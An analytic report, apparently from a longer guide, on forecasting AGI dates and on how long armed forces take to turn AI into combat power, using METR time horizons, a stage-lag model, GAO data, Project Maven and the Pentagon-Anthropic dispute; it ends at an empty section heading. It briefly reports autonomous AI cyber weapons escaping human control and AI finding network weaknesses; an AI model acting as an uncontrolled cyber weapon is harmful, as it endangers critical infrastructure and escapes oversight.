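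A forecast of AGI is of little use without a definition of AGI. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". The report grades its own predictions, and counted two of last year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. But Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will be able to grade the AGI prediction. Without a definition, two fair judges could look at the same AI in 2027 and reach opposite verdicts.

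### How forecasters arrive at their dates

In their April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues compare four main methods:

- Expert surveys collect the views of people who know the technology, but small changes in wording can move the answers by years. One analysis of a small set of past predictions found that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever anyone asks.
- Forecasting platforms and prediction markets react faster to news. Metaculus's median date fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. These sites need a definition narrow enough to settle the question, which probably makes their dates earlier.
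- Compute-based models estimate when available computing power will reach some threshold, such as the capacity of a human brain. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model gave a median around 2050, and later analyses with updated trends gave about 2030. Modest changes in the assumptions can move the result by decades.
- Trend extrapolation starts from observed progress, but it can't foresee a breakthrough or a plateau. Nor is it clear how closely test scores track general intelligence.

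Surveys, forecasting platforms and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues consider this shift more reliable than any particular year. They also stress that forecasters with similar training, using the same data and definition, often reach very different conclusions.

Faster forecasts have recently been more accurate, at least over short periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months generally took six to eighteen.

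The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made the same kind of mistake in the survey that produced the 2050 date. The panel forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

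Forecasters who correctly predict benchmark results can still be wrong about AGI. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that forecasters can expect similar progress on benchmarks and still give very different AGI dates, because they disagree about how much can be inferred from benchmark results. Company leaders also have money at stake. An analyst should probably give substantial weight to dates before 2030, but keep a good share of the probability for the panel's later dates.

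### What METR's time horizons measure

METR's "time horizon" is the most widely used measure of the pace of AI progress. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds in half of its attempts. A 27-hour horizon means tasks that would take a person 27 hours, however long the AI needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would pass a working month (about 170 hours) around September 2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in autumn 2028.

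The horizons are uncertain. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others take. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR has since added longer tasks.

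The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis with more allowance for errors in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, although one kind of systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. If horizons double every 3.6 months, even that error would shift the date of a milestone by only a little over four months.

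A larger problem is that the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, so it gives little evidence about physical work or about fighting an enemy who adapts. Whether the 50 per cent success rate is adequate also depends on the end point. It might be good enough for a hacker who can keep trying without being noticed, but it would be far too low for a disarming strike.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear which METR time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. Kokotajlo had earlier cut the horizon he required from three years to one, at 80 per cent reliability, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Turning the METR trend into an AGI date requires a similar judgement, which can affect the date more than the trend does.

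### Turning a forecast into a distribution

The analyst should start with the end point and choose the definition that fits it best. For a cyber edge, the Automated Coder is a reasonable stand-in because much of hacking is programming, although the definition does not cover stealth or knowledge of the target. For superiority in one theatre, an AI that outperforms top experts fits better than minimal AGI because new weapons depend on expertise in many fields. The time needed for any work that requires robots is then counted in the lag between the milestone and the end point.

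The next task is to turn the published numbers into probabilities for different dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80 per cent likely. Multiplying each percentage by 0.8 removes that condition:

| AGI has arrived by | If it arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
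| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |
| Later or never | – | 20% |

The overall chance reaches 50 per cent only around 2057, seven years after the median people usually quote, 2050. The calculation is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions, but it includes the 20 per cent chance of "later or never", which the 2050 median leaves out.

Forecasts in other forms need more judgement. Legg gives a 65 per cent chance before 2028 but no dates for the remaining 35 per cent. An analyst might put 25 points between 2028 and 2040 and the other 10 later or never, but should label that split as a guess. Hassabis gives a range with no probability. If his forecasts err as much as those of the company leaders Todd studied, his two to three years could become anything from two to nine, though Todd's evidence comes from much shorter forecasts. Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate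 slowdown. If an analyst accepts a 50 per cent chance on that assumption that AI will outperform experts before 2028, but sees a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 35 per cent (0.5 × 0.7).

Averaging forecasts that use different definitions produces a meaningless date. If one forecast puts minimal AGI in 2027 and another puts AGI, as the panel defines it, in 2050, their midpoint of about 2038 isn't a forecast of either milestone. An analyst who converts a forecast of one milestone into a forecast of another has to state the gap between them and who estimated it. For example, Legg estimates a gap of three to six years between minimal and full AGI, so if minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027, full AGI would arrive between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Because the gap is uncertain, the forecast should include it as a range.

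### How swapping definitions moves the date

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast differed by 69 years depending on how the milestone was defined. It was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labour". If an analyst expects military superiority in one theatre ten years after the milestone, the first definition puts that shift in 2057 and the second in 2126.

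Both forecasts are old, and the dates would probably be earlier today. Since the previous year's survey, the date for high-level machine intelligence had already moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation 48 years earlier.

The same milestone name can have different definitions. Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence in one place as machines outperforming humans at every task, and in another as machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. An AI system could meet the second standard and still be worse than a good surgeon or fighter pilot. The analyst should therefore check the wording of the original survey question before using the forecast date.

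The definition of AGI can affect policy advice as well as forecast dates. Sarma and colleagues report that in war games held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

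## Listing the stages between AI capability and combat power

A newly trained AGI would be a set of files on a company's servers. Before it could help win a war, a government would have to get hold of it, build something with it and give the result to enough trained people. The stage-lag model splits this process into six stages, gives each a duration and records which stages must wait for others.

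| Stage | What it starts with | What exists at the end |
|---|---|---|
| State access | An AI model, probably inside a company | Officials and engineers who can run the model on the data they need, including secret data |
| Building a military application | That access, and a specific job to do | A working prototype, such as a hacking tool, guidance software or a missile design |
| Testing and approval | The prototype | Evidence that it works against likely countermeasures, and permission to use it |
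| Production | An approved design | Enough weapons, ammunition and spare parts for the chosen end point |
| Training, doctrine and integration | Early copies or simulators, and people to train | Units that know how to fight with the system and have linked it to their sensors and other weapons |
| Fielding at a scale that affects a war | Equipment and trained units | Enough of both in the right place, with supplies, to change the result |

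A stage such as state access to AI models ends only when its result exists, which may be long after officials announce it. Private companies build the leading models, and Pruet and colleagues expect governments to gain access without controlling the timing or the priorities. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its cloud for top-secret government work, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). In January 2026, a strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the US Defense Department, set a target of providing access within 30 days of a model's public release.

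The department has sometimes been slow to deploy commercial models. In December 2025 officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its three million staff. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the two models arrived at the end of August 2026, and only for unclassified work. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing.

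Access can also be partial. One official said that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, where the official could not build AI agents or connect the AI to an inbox (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Even if the official was exaggerating, staff who can only chat with a model will develop applications much more slowly than engineers who can build on it. Governments can also lose access. In June 2026, parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, lost the use of Anthropic's Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

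How long testing takes depends partly on how much risk a government accepts. The Department of War created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by law. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at CNAS, told 80,000 Hours that the Chinese military might take more risks than the American one because it feels behind, and might deploy a drone with a high failure rate if Xi Jinping ordered it. But skipping a test leaves in place any fault it would have revealed, so some of the time saved may be lost when equipment fails in the field.

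Doctrine is easy to underrate because it produces nothing visible. The army that had the first tanks still had to work out how to use them. Scharre thinks that in most military revolutions, finding the best way to use a technology mattered more than getting it first.

### Adding up the stages

Suppose that a state wants a new AI-designed missile and that the stages take these invented times:

- access: 0.5 years
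- development: 1 year
- testing and approval: 1 year
- production: 3 years
- training, doctrine and integration: 2 years

Fielding adds no time of its own here, because units receive the missiles as factories make them. If every stage has to wait for the one before it, the durations add:

**0.5 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 7.5 years**

If crews can train while the factories work, those two stages contribute only the longer of their durations:

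**0.5 + 1 + 1 + max(3, 2) = 5.5 years**

The same rule works for more complicated plans. Each stage starts once all the stages it depends on have finished. If the milestone arrives at the start of 2032, the state has access by mid-2032, a prototype by mid-2033 and an approved design by mid-2034. Crews finish training in mid-2036 and factories finish in mid-2037, which is when the state has the force it wanted.

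Stages can also partly overlap. Crews may have nothing to train on until the first missiles arrive. If they wait a year, they finish training in mid-2037, when the factories also finish, and the total is still 5.5 years. If they wait two years, the total rises to 6.5 years.

Two stages planned to run at the same time may need the same people. An air force might plan to test one drone while teaching crews to fly another, then find that both jobs need its few experienced pilots. For this reason, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, tells schedulers in its *Ten Best Practices* to list the labour, equipment and facilities each activity needs and check that they will be available.

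### The critical path

GAO defines the critical path as "the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities". Its length determines the earliest possible finish. In the example, the critical path runs through access, development, testing and production. Training is off the critical path and has a year of "float", so it could take a year longer without delaying the finish.

Shortening a stage that is off the critical path therefore changes nothing, however impressive the improvement:

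| Change to the example | Total lag |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5 years |
| AI tutors cut training from 2 years to 1 | 5.5 years |
| AI makes development ten times as fast | 4.6 years |
| Production falls from 3 years to 2 | 4.5 years |
| Production falls from 3 years to 1 | 4.5 years |
| Production and training both fall to 1 year | 3.5 years |

Cutting production from three years to one saves only a year, because the critical path then runs through training, which is now the longer stage. The AI tutors, which saved no time while production was the longer stage, would now save another year. For this reason, GAO's *Critical Path Management* tells managers to recalculate the path after every update. An analyst should do the same after every change to an estimate, and should be suspicious of claims that AI will speed up some military task tenfold unless the task is on the critical path.

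GAO also warns that the path that looks longest may not be the one most likely to cause a delay. Suppose the factories have made similar missiles before and will almost certainly need three years, while nobody knows whether the new doctrine will take one year or six. Doctrine is then more likely to cause a long delay, even though the best guess is that production will take longer.

### Software, drones and major platforms

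Which stages take longest depends on the kind of capability. In the table below, training happens alongside production. The eleven years of production for a major platform match the schedule of the first Columbia-class submarine, and the other durations are invented.

| Stage (years) | Software, such as a cyber tool | Cheap hardware, such as drones | Major platform, such as a submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
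| Access | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Development | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Testing and approval | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Production | 0 | 1.5 | 11 |
| Training, doctrine and integration | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **2.25** | **4** | **18.5** |

**Software** has almost no production stage, because copying a program is nearly free once there are computers to run it. Scharre expects AI to affect cyber warfare much faster than physical warfare. Rodriguez, summarizing the interview, explains that logistics limit physical warfare, while cyber operations take place in AI's "native environment". The NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos model fits this view. Anthropic disclosed the model in April 2026, and the NSA was among a small group of early testers. By late June the agency had reportedly used it to find several weaknesses in its own systems (Gizmodo, *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA's Most Sensitive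 Systems 'in Hours'*, 2026).

But the NSA was free to test those networks. Against a rival, operators would also need a way in, an understanding of the systems they reached, and permission to do damage. Most of the lag for software therefore comes from access, approval and integration.

Integration is also likely to delay the use of AI for intelligence and planning. Two authors quoted by The Washington Times (2026) say that the American military spends two years writing an operational plan, and that the finished plan is often already out of date. AI could probably draft such a plan in days. But the same authors point out that the military cannot quickly connect its sensors to its weapons, and writing plans faster is less useful if forces cannot carry them out at that speed.

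Defeating a great power with a cyber tool is also much harder than getting the tool into service. Weisiger points out that no cyberattack has ever disabled an adversary's whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had a strong incentive to use every capability it had. Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that autonomous cyber weapons could cause a catastrophe, partly because people would lose control of them. But a state would struggle to gain an advantage from a weapon it could not control.

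Weisiger's evidence comes from attacks that people planned, and AI could run far more of them at once. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges and is widely believed to be American and Israeli, is an exception to his point about networks kept physically disconnected. Scharre notes that the program spread across such networks without anyone directing it. He still doubts that AI will clearly favour attackers, because finding a flaw is most of the work of fixing it, and AI may write software with fewer flaws. But attackers may be more willing than defenders to release an AI whose behaviour they cannot predict.

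AI capability could therefore plausibly produce an edge in cyber operations after a short lag. For a cyberattack capable of deciding a war between great powers, the final stage, fielding at a scale that affects the war, might take much longer or never finish.

**Cheap hardware** needs factories, but each drone is simple, and a state with production lines can make thousands a month. In the invented figures, training and doctrine take slightly longer than production, so faster factories would save no time. That could easily be true of swarms, although production would probably be the longer stage if the state had no drone factories. Scharre says that most drones in Ukraine have a remote pilot and do not cooperate with one another. Ten thousand drones that coordinated their attacks would be much more effective than ten thousand that each looked for a target alone. Armies have platoons, companies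 and battalions because one commander cannot direct 10,000 soldiers individually. A swarm does not have that limit, so an army might have to reorganise its command structure to get the most out of one. Scharre expects swarm warfare to develop over several decades.

For **major platforms**, production accounts for most of the lag, followed by development and testing. AI could speed up design, but in the table, eliminating development entirely would still leave 13.5 years. Physical testing is also hard to speed up. Lavelle points out in his Modern War Institute article that a laboratory still has to make and measure any new material or propulsion system that AI proposes. The stages may also change order, since a navy has to build a submarine before it can test it at sea.

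When production takes a long time, the equipment may also be out of date when it arrives, as in the submarine-detection scenario from Pruet and colleagues. A state that ordered its main platforms before AGI may therefore lose strength while it waits for them.

Different kinds of capability can lead to the same end point. If AI could find submarines by reanalysing recordings a navy already had, the lag would be closer to those in the software column. If it needed thousands of new seabed sensors, the lag would include years of manufacturing and installation. The analyst should estimate a separate lag for each route and note which could finish first.

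### Preparation before the milestone

The lag includes only the work left when AI reaches the milestone. A force that already has drones, networks and trained crews may need little more than a software update.

Suppose that the state in the earlier example wants better AI for drones instead of a new missile, and that it has already built the drones and trained people to fly them. It still needs access, development and testing, followed by perhaps six months of retraining:

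**0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 3 years**

The US military already updates some of its AI in this way. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how Central Command used Claude in Operation Epic Fury, a recent American campaign, through Palantir's existing Maven Smart System platform. After the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it had to replace Claude. In September 2026, about six months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, its technology chief, Emil Michael, told Vincent and other reporters that Maven had switched to other models months earlier. The Pentagon did not have to rebuild the platform or wait for a factory to produce new equipment, although replacing one chatbot with another of similar ability is easier than introducing a new way to fight.

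Lavelle wants the United States to build production lines for drones and other uncrewed vehicles before the software to run them is good enough, so that the hardware is ready when the software is. He suggests steady orders for large numbers of cheap, short-lived weapons. He also wants satellite links on every platform, and claims that any part of the force that cannot send its data to an American data centre will not benefit directly from AGI. This claim is too strong, since AI already guides drones in Ukraine after jamming has cut the link.

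Preparation is one reason why the lag grows when AGI comes early. Suppose a drone-building programme will finish at the start of 2034 whatever happens in AI:

| AGI arrives (start of) | Software ready | Drones ready | After six months of retraining | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | Mid-2034 | Start of 2034 | Start of 2035 | 3 years |
| 2030 | Mid-2032 | Start of 2034 | Mid-2034 | 4.5 years |

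AGI arrives two years earlier in the second case, but the military balance shifts only six months earlier, because the software can't be used until the drones are available.

A well-prepared rival can also overtake the state that reaches AGI first. If an unprepared leader needs 5.5 years to field forces that use AGI, and a prepared rival reaches AGI a year later but needs only three, the rival fields its forces four years after the leader reaches AGI, 18 months before the leader fields its own. Scharre similarly argues that a lead of six to twelve months over Chinese companies "means nothing", because he thinks the US military is at least five years behind the frontier in adopting AI. His conclusion holds only if the two militaries adopt AI at different speeds. If both took five years, a country with a one-year lead would still field its forces a year earlier.

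A state that prepares for AGI in advance may stock the wrong equipment. It might fill its warehouses with drones whose onboard computers are too weak for the new software, or discover that AI can design something much better. In the second case, a software update would quickly improve the existing drones, but the state would still have to wait for factories to produce the new design.

### Limits of the stage-lag model

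Work often has to return to an earlier stage, as when a prototype fails its tests and goes back to the engineers. Suppose half of all attempts fail, and each new attempt takes another year of development and a year of testing. The state will need two attempts on average, so those stages will take four years instead of two, and the total in the missile example will rise from 5.5 years to 7.5. That estimate is probably too high, because second attempts are usually quicker than first ones, but it is better than assuming that everything works the first time.

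Operators' feedback continues to improve a weapon after it is fielded. Lavelle gives the example of the P-51 Mustang, an American fighter of the Second World War. Pilots reported that its range and its performance at altitude were poor, and engineers fitted the Merlin engine, which made it far more effective. A forecast based on the first deliveries would have dated the aircraft's effect on the air war too early. With software the same cycle can be much shorter, and the Department of War wants feedback from operators "within days not years". Because a weapon might arrive early, work badly and become decisive only after several updates, the analyst should date the version that meets the end point.

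The durations can also change while the stages are under way. AI will keep improving after the milestone, and a war could make a government spend more, accept more risk or lose the factories it was counting on.

Some stages may never finish. A legislature might refuse the money, or commanders might not trust the system. If each of the six stages had an independent 90 per cent chance of being completed, the chance of completing all six would be 53 per cent. The chances are probably not independent, because a government determined enough to push a weapon through testing will probably also pay to produce it. Multiplying them may therefore make failure look too likely.

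## Estimating how long armed forces take to adopt AI

A stage-lag model requires data on how long each stage actually takes. Most of the available data come from the United States, whose auditors publish how long its weapons programs take. The times range from a few months for replacing one AI model with another to more than a decade for a ship or aircraft.

### What the averages for weapons measure

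GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes. The average time for a major programme to deliver a capability has risen to just over 12 years. GAO counts from a programme's start to "initial operational capability", which usually means that some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. The 43 major programmes that had reached that point took 11 years on average, and another 17 were expected to take more than 12.

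The true average is probably higher. GAO left out six programmes that have not yet set a new date, most of them after long delays. The average also cannot include programmes that never deliver. The Army spent more than seven years on the M-10 Booker, an armoured vehicle, before ending the programme. In late 2025 the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling OCX, a ground system for controlling GPS satellites, after 13 years and more than $7 billion.

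Initial operational capability also comes too early to mark a shift in the military balance, because a few units with a new aircraft would not give a state superiority in a theatre. If AGI arrived at the start of 2032 and a 12-year bomber programme began a year later, the first bombers would enter service in 2045, with most of the fleet still to be built.

The Pentagon has a faster route called the "middle tier of acquisition", which gives a programme five years to build a prototype or field a system. That limit covers only one step, and a programme may need others before troops have anything to use. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that took this route began with immature technology, which usually means nobody had shown it working in realistic conditions. GAO found that many such programmes could not mature their technology in time. The F-15EX, an updated version of an old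 fighter, began with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years.

Unlike the F-15EX, a weapon invented by AGI would almost by definition rely on immature technology. Moving a technology up a single level of GAO's maturity scale can take several years, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*. Uncrewed weapons can also be slow to develop. The Navy began work on the Orca, a large undersea drone, in 2017 and received the first prototype in September 2025.

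These figures fit ships and aircraft much better than software. GAO chose programmes partly by cost, so most of them are ships, aircraft, missiles and satellites. It also excluded programmes that used the Pentagon's separate route for buying software. A shipyard has to finish most of a ship before a crew can use it, whereas programmers can release a basic version and improve it every week. But armed forces can still be slow to buy software. Much of OCX is software, and in 2019 GAO found that its developers had a growing list of unresolved problems because they had not incorporated users' feedback.

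### Project Maven

Maven is probably the best-known case of an armed force adopting AI software. The Pentagon began it in 2017 to automate analysis of drone video. The following year, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's involvement, and Google soon announced it would not renew its contract. Palantir now supplies the Maven Smart System, which helps staff find and choose targets.

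*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports figures from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Before Maven, staff processed fewer than 100 targets a day. Computer vision, which recognises objects in images, raised that to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude, a frontier language model, raised it to 5,000.

Nine years passed between the start of Maven and its heavy use in the 2026 war with Iran, although part of that time was spent waiting for better AI. Claude took only about eight months to go from a contract to use in the war, but it was added to a platform people already used. Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and by March 2026 the military had used Claude in the war, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

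American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. If the official's figure is right, Maven could process almost fifteen times as many. Aircraft, munitions, approvals or a shortage of worthwhile targets must therefore have limited the number of strikes, and an even faster Maven would have done little to increase it.

Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American strikes on Iran but brought no strategic success and did not change how the United States fights. He compares counting targets to counting the bombs dropped on Vietnam, which was also a poor measure of progress. An analyst should therefore estimate when AI will change military results, not when it will increase the number of strikes. But Iran is weaker evidence about a war between great powers, because bombing may have been the wrong tool for what the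 United States wanted there. In a battle over Taiwan, finding ships and mobile launchers quickly could matter a great deal.

### Getting a model, and keeping it

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 sets some of the most ambitious official targets for adoption. Besides setting a 30-day target for new models, the Department of War launched seven "pace-setting projects" and gave each six months to show something to its first users. One of them, Open Arsenal, is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". In the strategy, the department tells officials that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

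These targets are best treated as the low end of a range. Forecast International points out that the strategy was the Pentagon's third on AI in about four years. Much work also remains after a demonstration before a unit can fight with the result. The roughly eight-month wait for Grok on GenAI.mil was not quite a test of the 30-day target, because approving a new supplier should take longer than updating an existing supplier's model.

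A government can also lose a model it already has. Claude was the first model approved for classified military networks and, until early 2026, the only one, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and its January strategy already required similar wording in every AI contract within 180 days. After talks failed, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, with six months to phase out its products. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

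The dispute shows how long an armed force takes to replace an AI model it depends on. In March the head of a government contractor said certifying a replacement for classified networks could take 12 to 18 months. On 10 September Emil Michael told Vincent about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved. By 5 October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to a BBC report cited in iNews24's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026). The change took seven months, longer than planned but about half the contractor's estimate.

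The official dates don't reflect some of the disruption. Air Force Times reports that staff went back to Microsoft Excel for work Claude had done, and that developers stood to lose the AI agents they had built. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, replacing the model takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer.

The Pentagon now depends less on any one company. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies for use on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). These agreements will not help much if only one company has AGI at first and it refuses the government's terms. A 20 per cent chance of a one-year dispute adds only about ten weeks to the average lag, but if the dispute happens, it could use up all of a one-year AI lead.

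### Eight barriers, and what a war would do to them

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight kinds, using autonomous drones as his main case. He asks which of them would remain in a total war against an equal, such as China. The table gives one of his examples of each kind.

| Barrier | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-recognition models that run on small devices do about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions | Money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain |
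| Cultural inertia | The Army paired Apache helicopters with an ageing drone, the Shadow, from 2014 to 2025, although the pairing did not make units more effective | Slows the early stages, then gives way |
| Bureaucratic processes | The Replicator programme promised thousands of drones within two years and had delivered hundreds by its August 2025 deadline | Mostly removed |
| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk drone | Among the first to go |
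| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths | Factories would expand, but missing components would take years to replace |
| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew a year after its 2012 contract, but was not cleared for operations until 2019 | Much faster, with a minimum standard of safety |
| Integration | A warship's captain put off an AI software update during fighting with the Houthis in 2024, unsure about using it in combat | Remains difficult |
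| Oversight | Pilots waited up to an hour for permission to fire in Afghanistan in the late 2010s | Partly relaxed, but people would still approve the use of force |

War can greatly speed up testing. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system, and it can now do so in as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that when a new drone fails, "we simply stop using it." That works when a drone costs a few hundred dollars and another is available, but a navy can't simply stop using a submarine that fails.

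Integration improves much less. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and the first arrived in August 2024. Ukraine then needed several more months, with crashes linked to pilot error, before it could fly them consistently. This took well over a year even though the F-16 is a well-understood aircraft, Ukraine assigned top pilots to it, and the country was fighting for its survival.

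A smaller war may remove few of the barriers. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the US Army and Marine Corps took several years to seriously begin rewriting their counterinsurgency doctrine. Troops urgently asked for vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, and delays of several years in supplying them led to hundreds of deaths. A forecaster should therefore not assume that a state will adopt AI at wartime speed just because it is at war somewhere. Even a great-power war might end before the barriers were removed, so Steckler puts more weight on what an armed force has built and practised with beforehand.

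His examples probably make adoption look a little too slow, because he chose most of them to show things going wrong. One clear success he includes is LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. In summer 2025, SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract to make LUCAS, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. It used a proven design and did not require the force to fight in a new way.

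### Why some forces adopt faster

Adoption-capacity theory's two tests, cost and reorganisation, help explain the difference between LUCAS and the Shadow. Horowitz (2018) writes in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that cost depends on the unit price and on whether the technology is commercial or purely military. Reorganisation is hardest when the innovation disrupts what a force sees as its main job, or lowers the status of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

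Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, so it saw carriers as a source of spotter planes for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and changed naval warfare. The US Army made a similar mistake with the Shadow drone, which it treated as an accessory for helicopter pilots. In 2021, the Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to pairing Shadows with helicopters.

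By Horowitz's two tests, a new model inside Maven should spread quickly, because it is cheap and nobody loses a command. Drone swarms should take longer than one would expect from their price, because they threaten pilots' careers and require new units. Submarines are expensive, but a navy already knows how to use a better one. The theory ranks innovations but does not estimate how many years each will take. Horowitz built it for major military innovations and says it needs adapting for AI, which he compares to electricity or the combustion engine.

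The theory also bears on how long an advantage would last. If military AI closely resembles commercial AI, Horowitz expects it to spread quickly and leave the first state to adopt it with little advantage. If the most important uses come out of military research, rivals will find them harder to copy.

In his work on the "innovation fallacy", as Steckler summarises it, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a state gains a transformative military advantage through its capacity to spread a technology, not merely by inventing it. If Ding is right, analysts should spend at least as much effort estimating how long each state's armed forces will take to adopt AI as predicting which state will reach AGI first. His argument is weaker for capabilities that a small team could use, such as a single devastating cyberattack, because those hardly need to spread.

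China's lags are much harder to estimate because China publishes nothing like GAO's audits. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that old bureaucracy, the budgeting system and relations between the president and Congress could slow American adoption. China's government does not have to bargain with an independent legislature, and Steckler thinks it has invested in the means of spreading technology, which the United States lacks. He also cites reports that China is training soldiers to deceive enemy AI. None of this measures how long a Chinese unit takes to get a new system and learn to fight with it. A reasonable starting point is to apply the American figures to China with a wider range, and to shorten the central estimate for drones because China already makes most of the world's drones.

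### Present-day lags

The table below estimates how long the US military would take, at today's speed, to go from AI that is good enough for a job to units using the result in operations. It does not account for AI speeding up the work, or for the time needed to build equipment in the numbers a great-power war would require. An analyst could assume roughly a one-in-ten chance that adoption takes less time than the low figure, and the same chance that it takes more than the high figure, but that is also a judgement, because a handful of cases cannot establish percentiles.

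The cases end at different points. Maven's nine years run to its heavy use in a war, while LUCAS's one year runs only to its first combat flights. The last row covers changes that go beyond one system, such as reorganising an army around swarms. Its low figure comes from Ukraine, which was invaded in 2022 and trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. For comparison, the US Army took 12 years, from 2013 to 2025, to replace its fitness test.

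In a total war, estimates for software and cheap drones should move towards the low figures. Estimates for major platforms should move less, because testing and construction would still take years.

| Capability | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI model in software that units already use | 1 month (Pentagon target) | 8 months (judgement, based on Claude and Grok) | 18 months (GPT-4 on top-secret networks) |
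| New software, such as a cyber or planning tool | 1 year (judgement) | 3 years (judgement) | 9 years (Maven) |
| Cheap hardware, such as attack drones | 1 year (LUCAS) | 4 years (judgement) | 8 years (judgement) |
| Major platform or complex weapon | 5 years (F-15EX) | 12 years (GAO average) | 16 years (THAAD missile defence, 1992 to 2008) |
| New way of fighting across a whole force | 3 years (Ukraine, in a war for survival) | 10 years (judgement) | 20 years or never (judgement) |

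## Allowing for how fast AI improves after the milestone

AI would probably keep improving after AGI, while a state was still working through the other stages. How fast it improves can therefore change the date of the military shift, even when the date of AGI is fixed. Suppose AGI arrives at the start of 2032 and a state begins work on a new missile. If superintelligence follows within a year, it can help with the design, the tests and the factories. If it doesn't arrive until 2042, the missiles will probably already be in service.

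### Three speeds in calendar time

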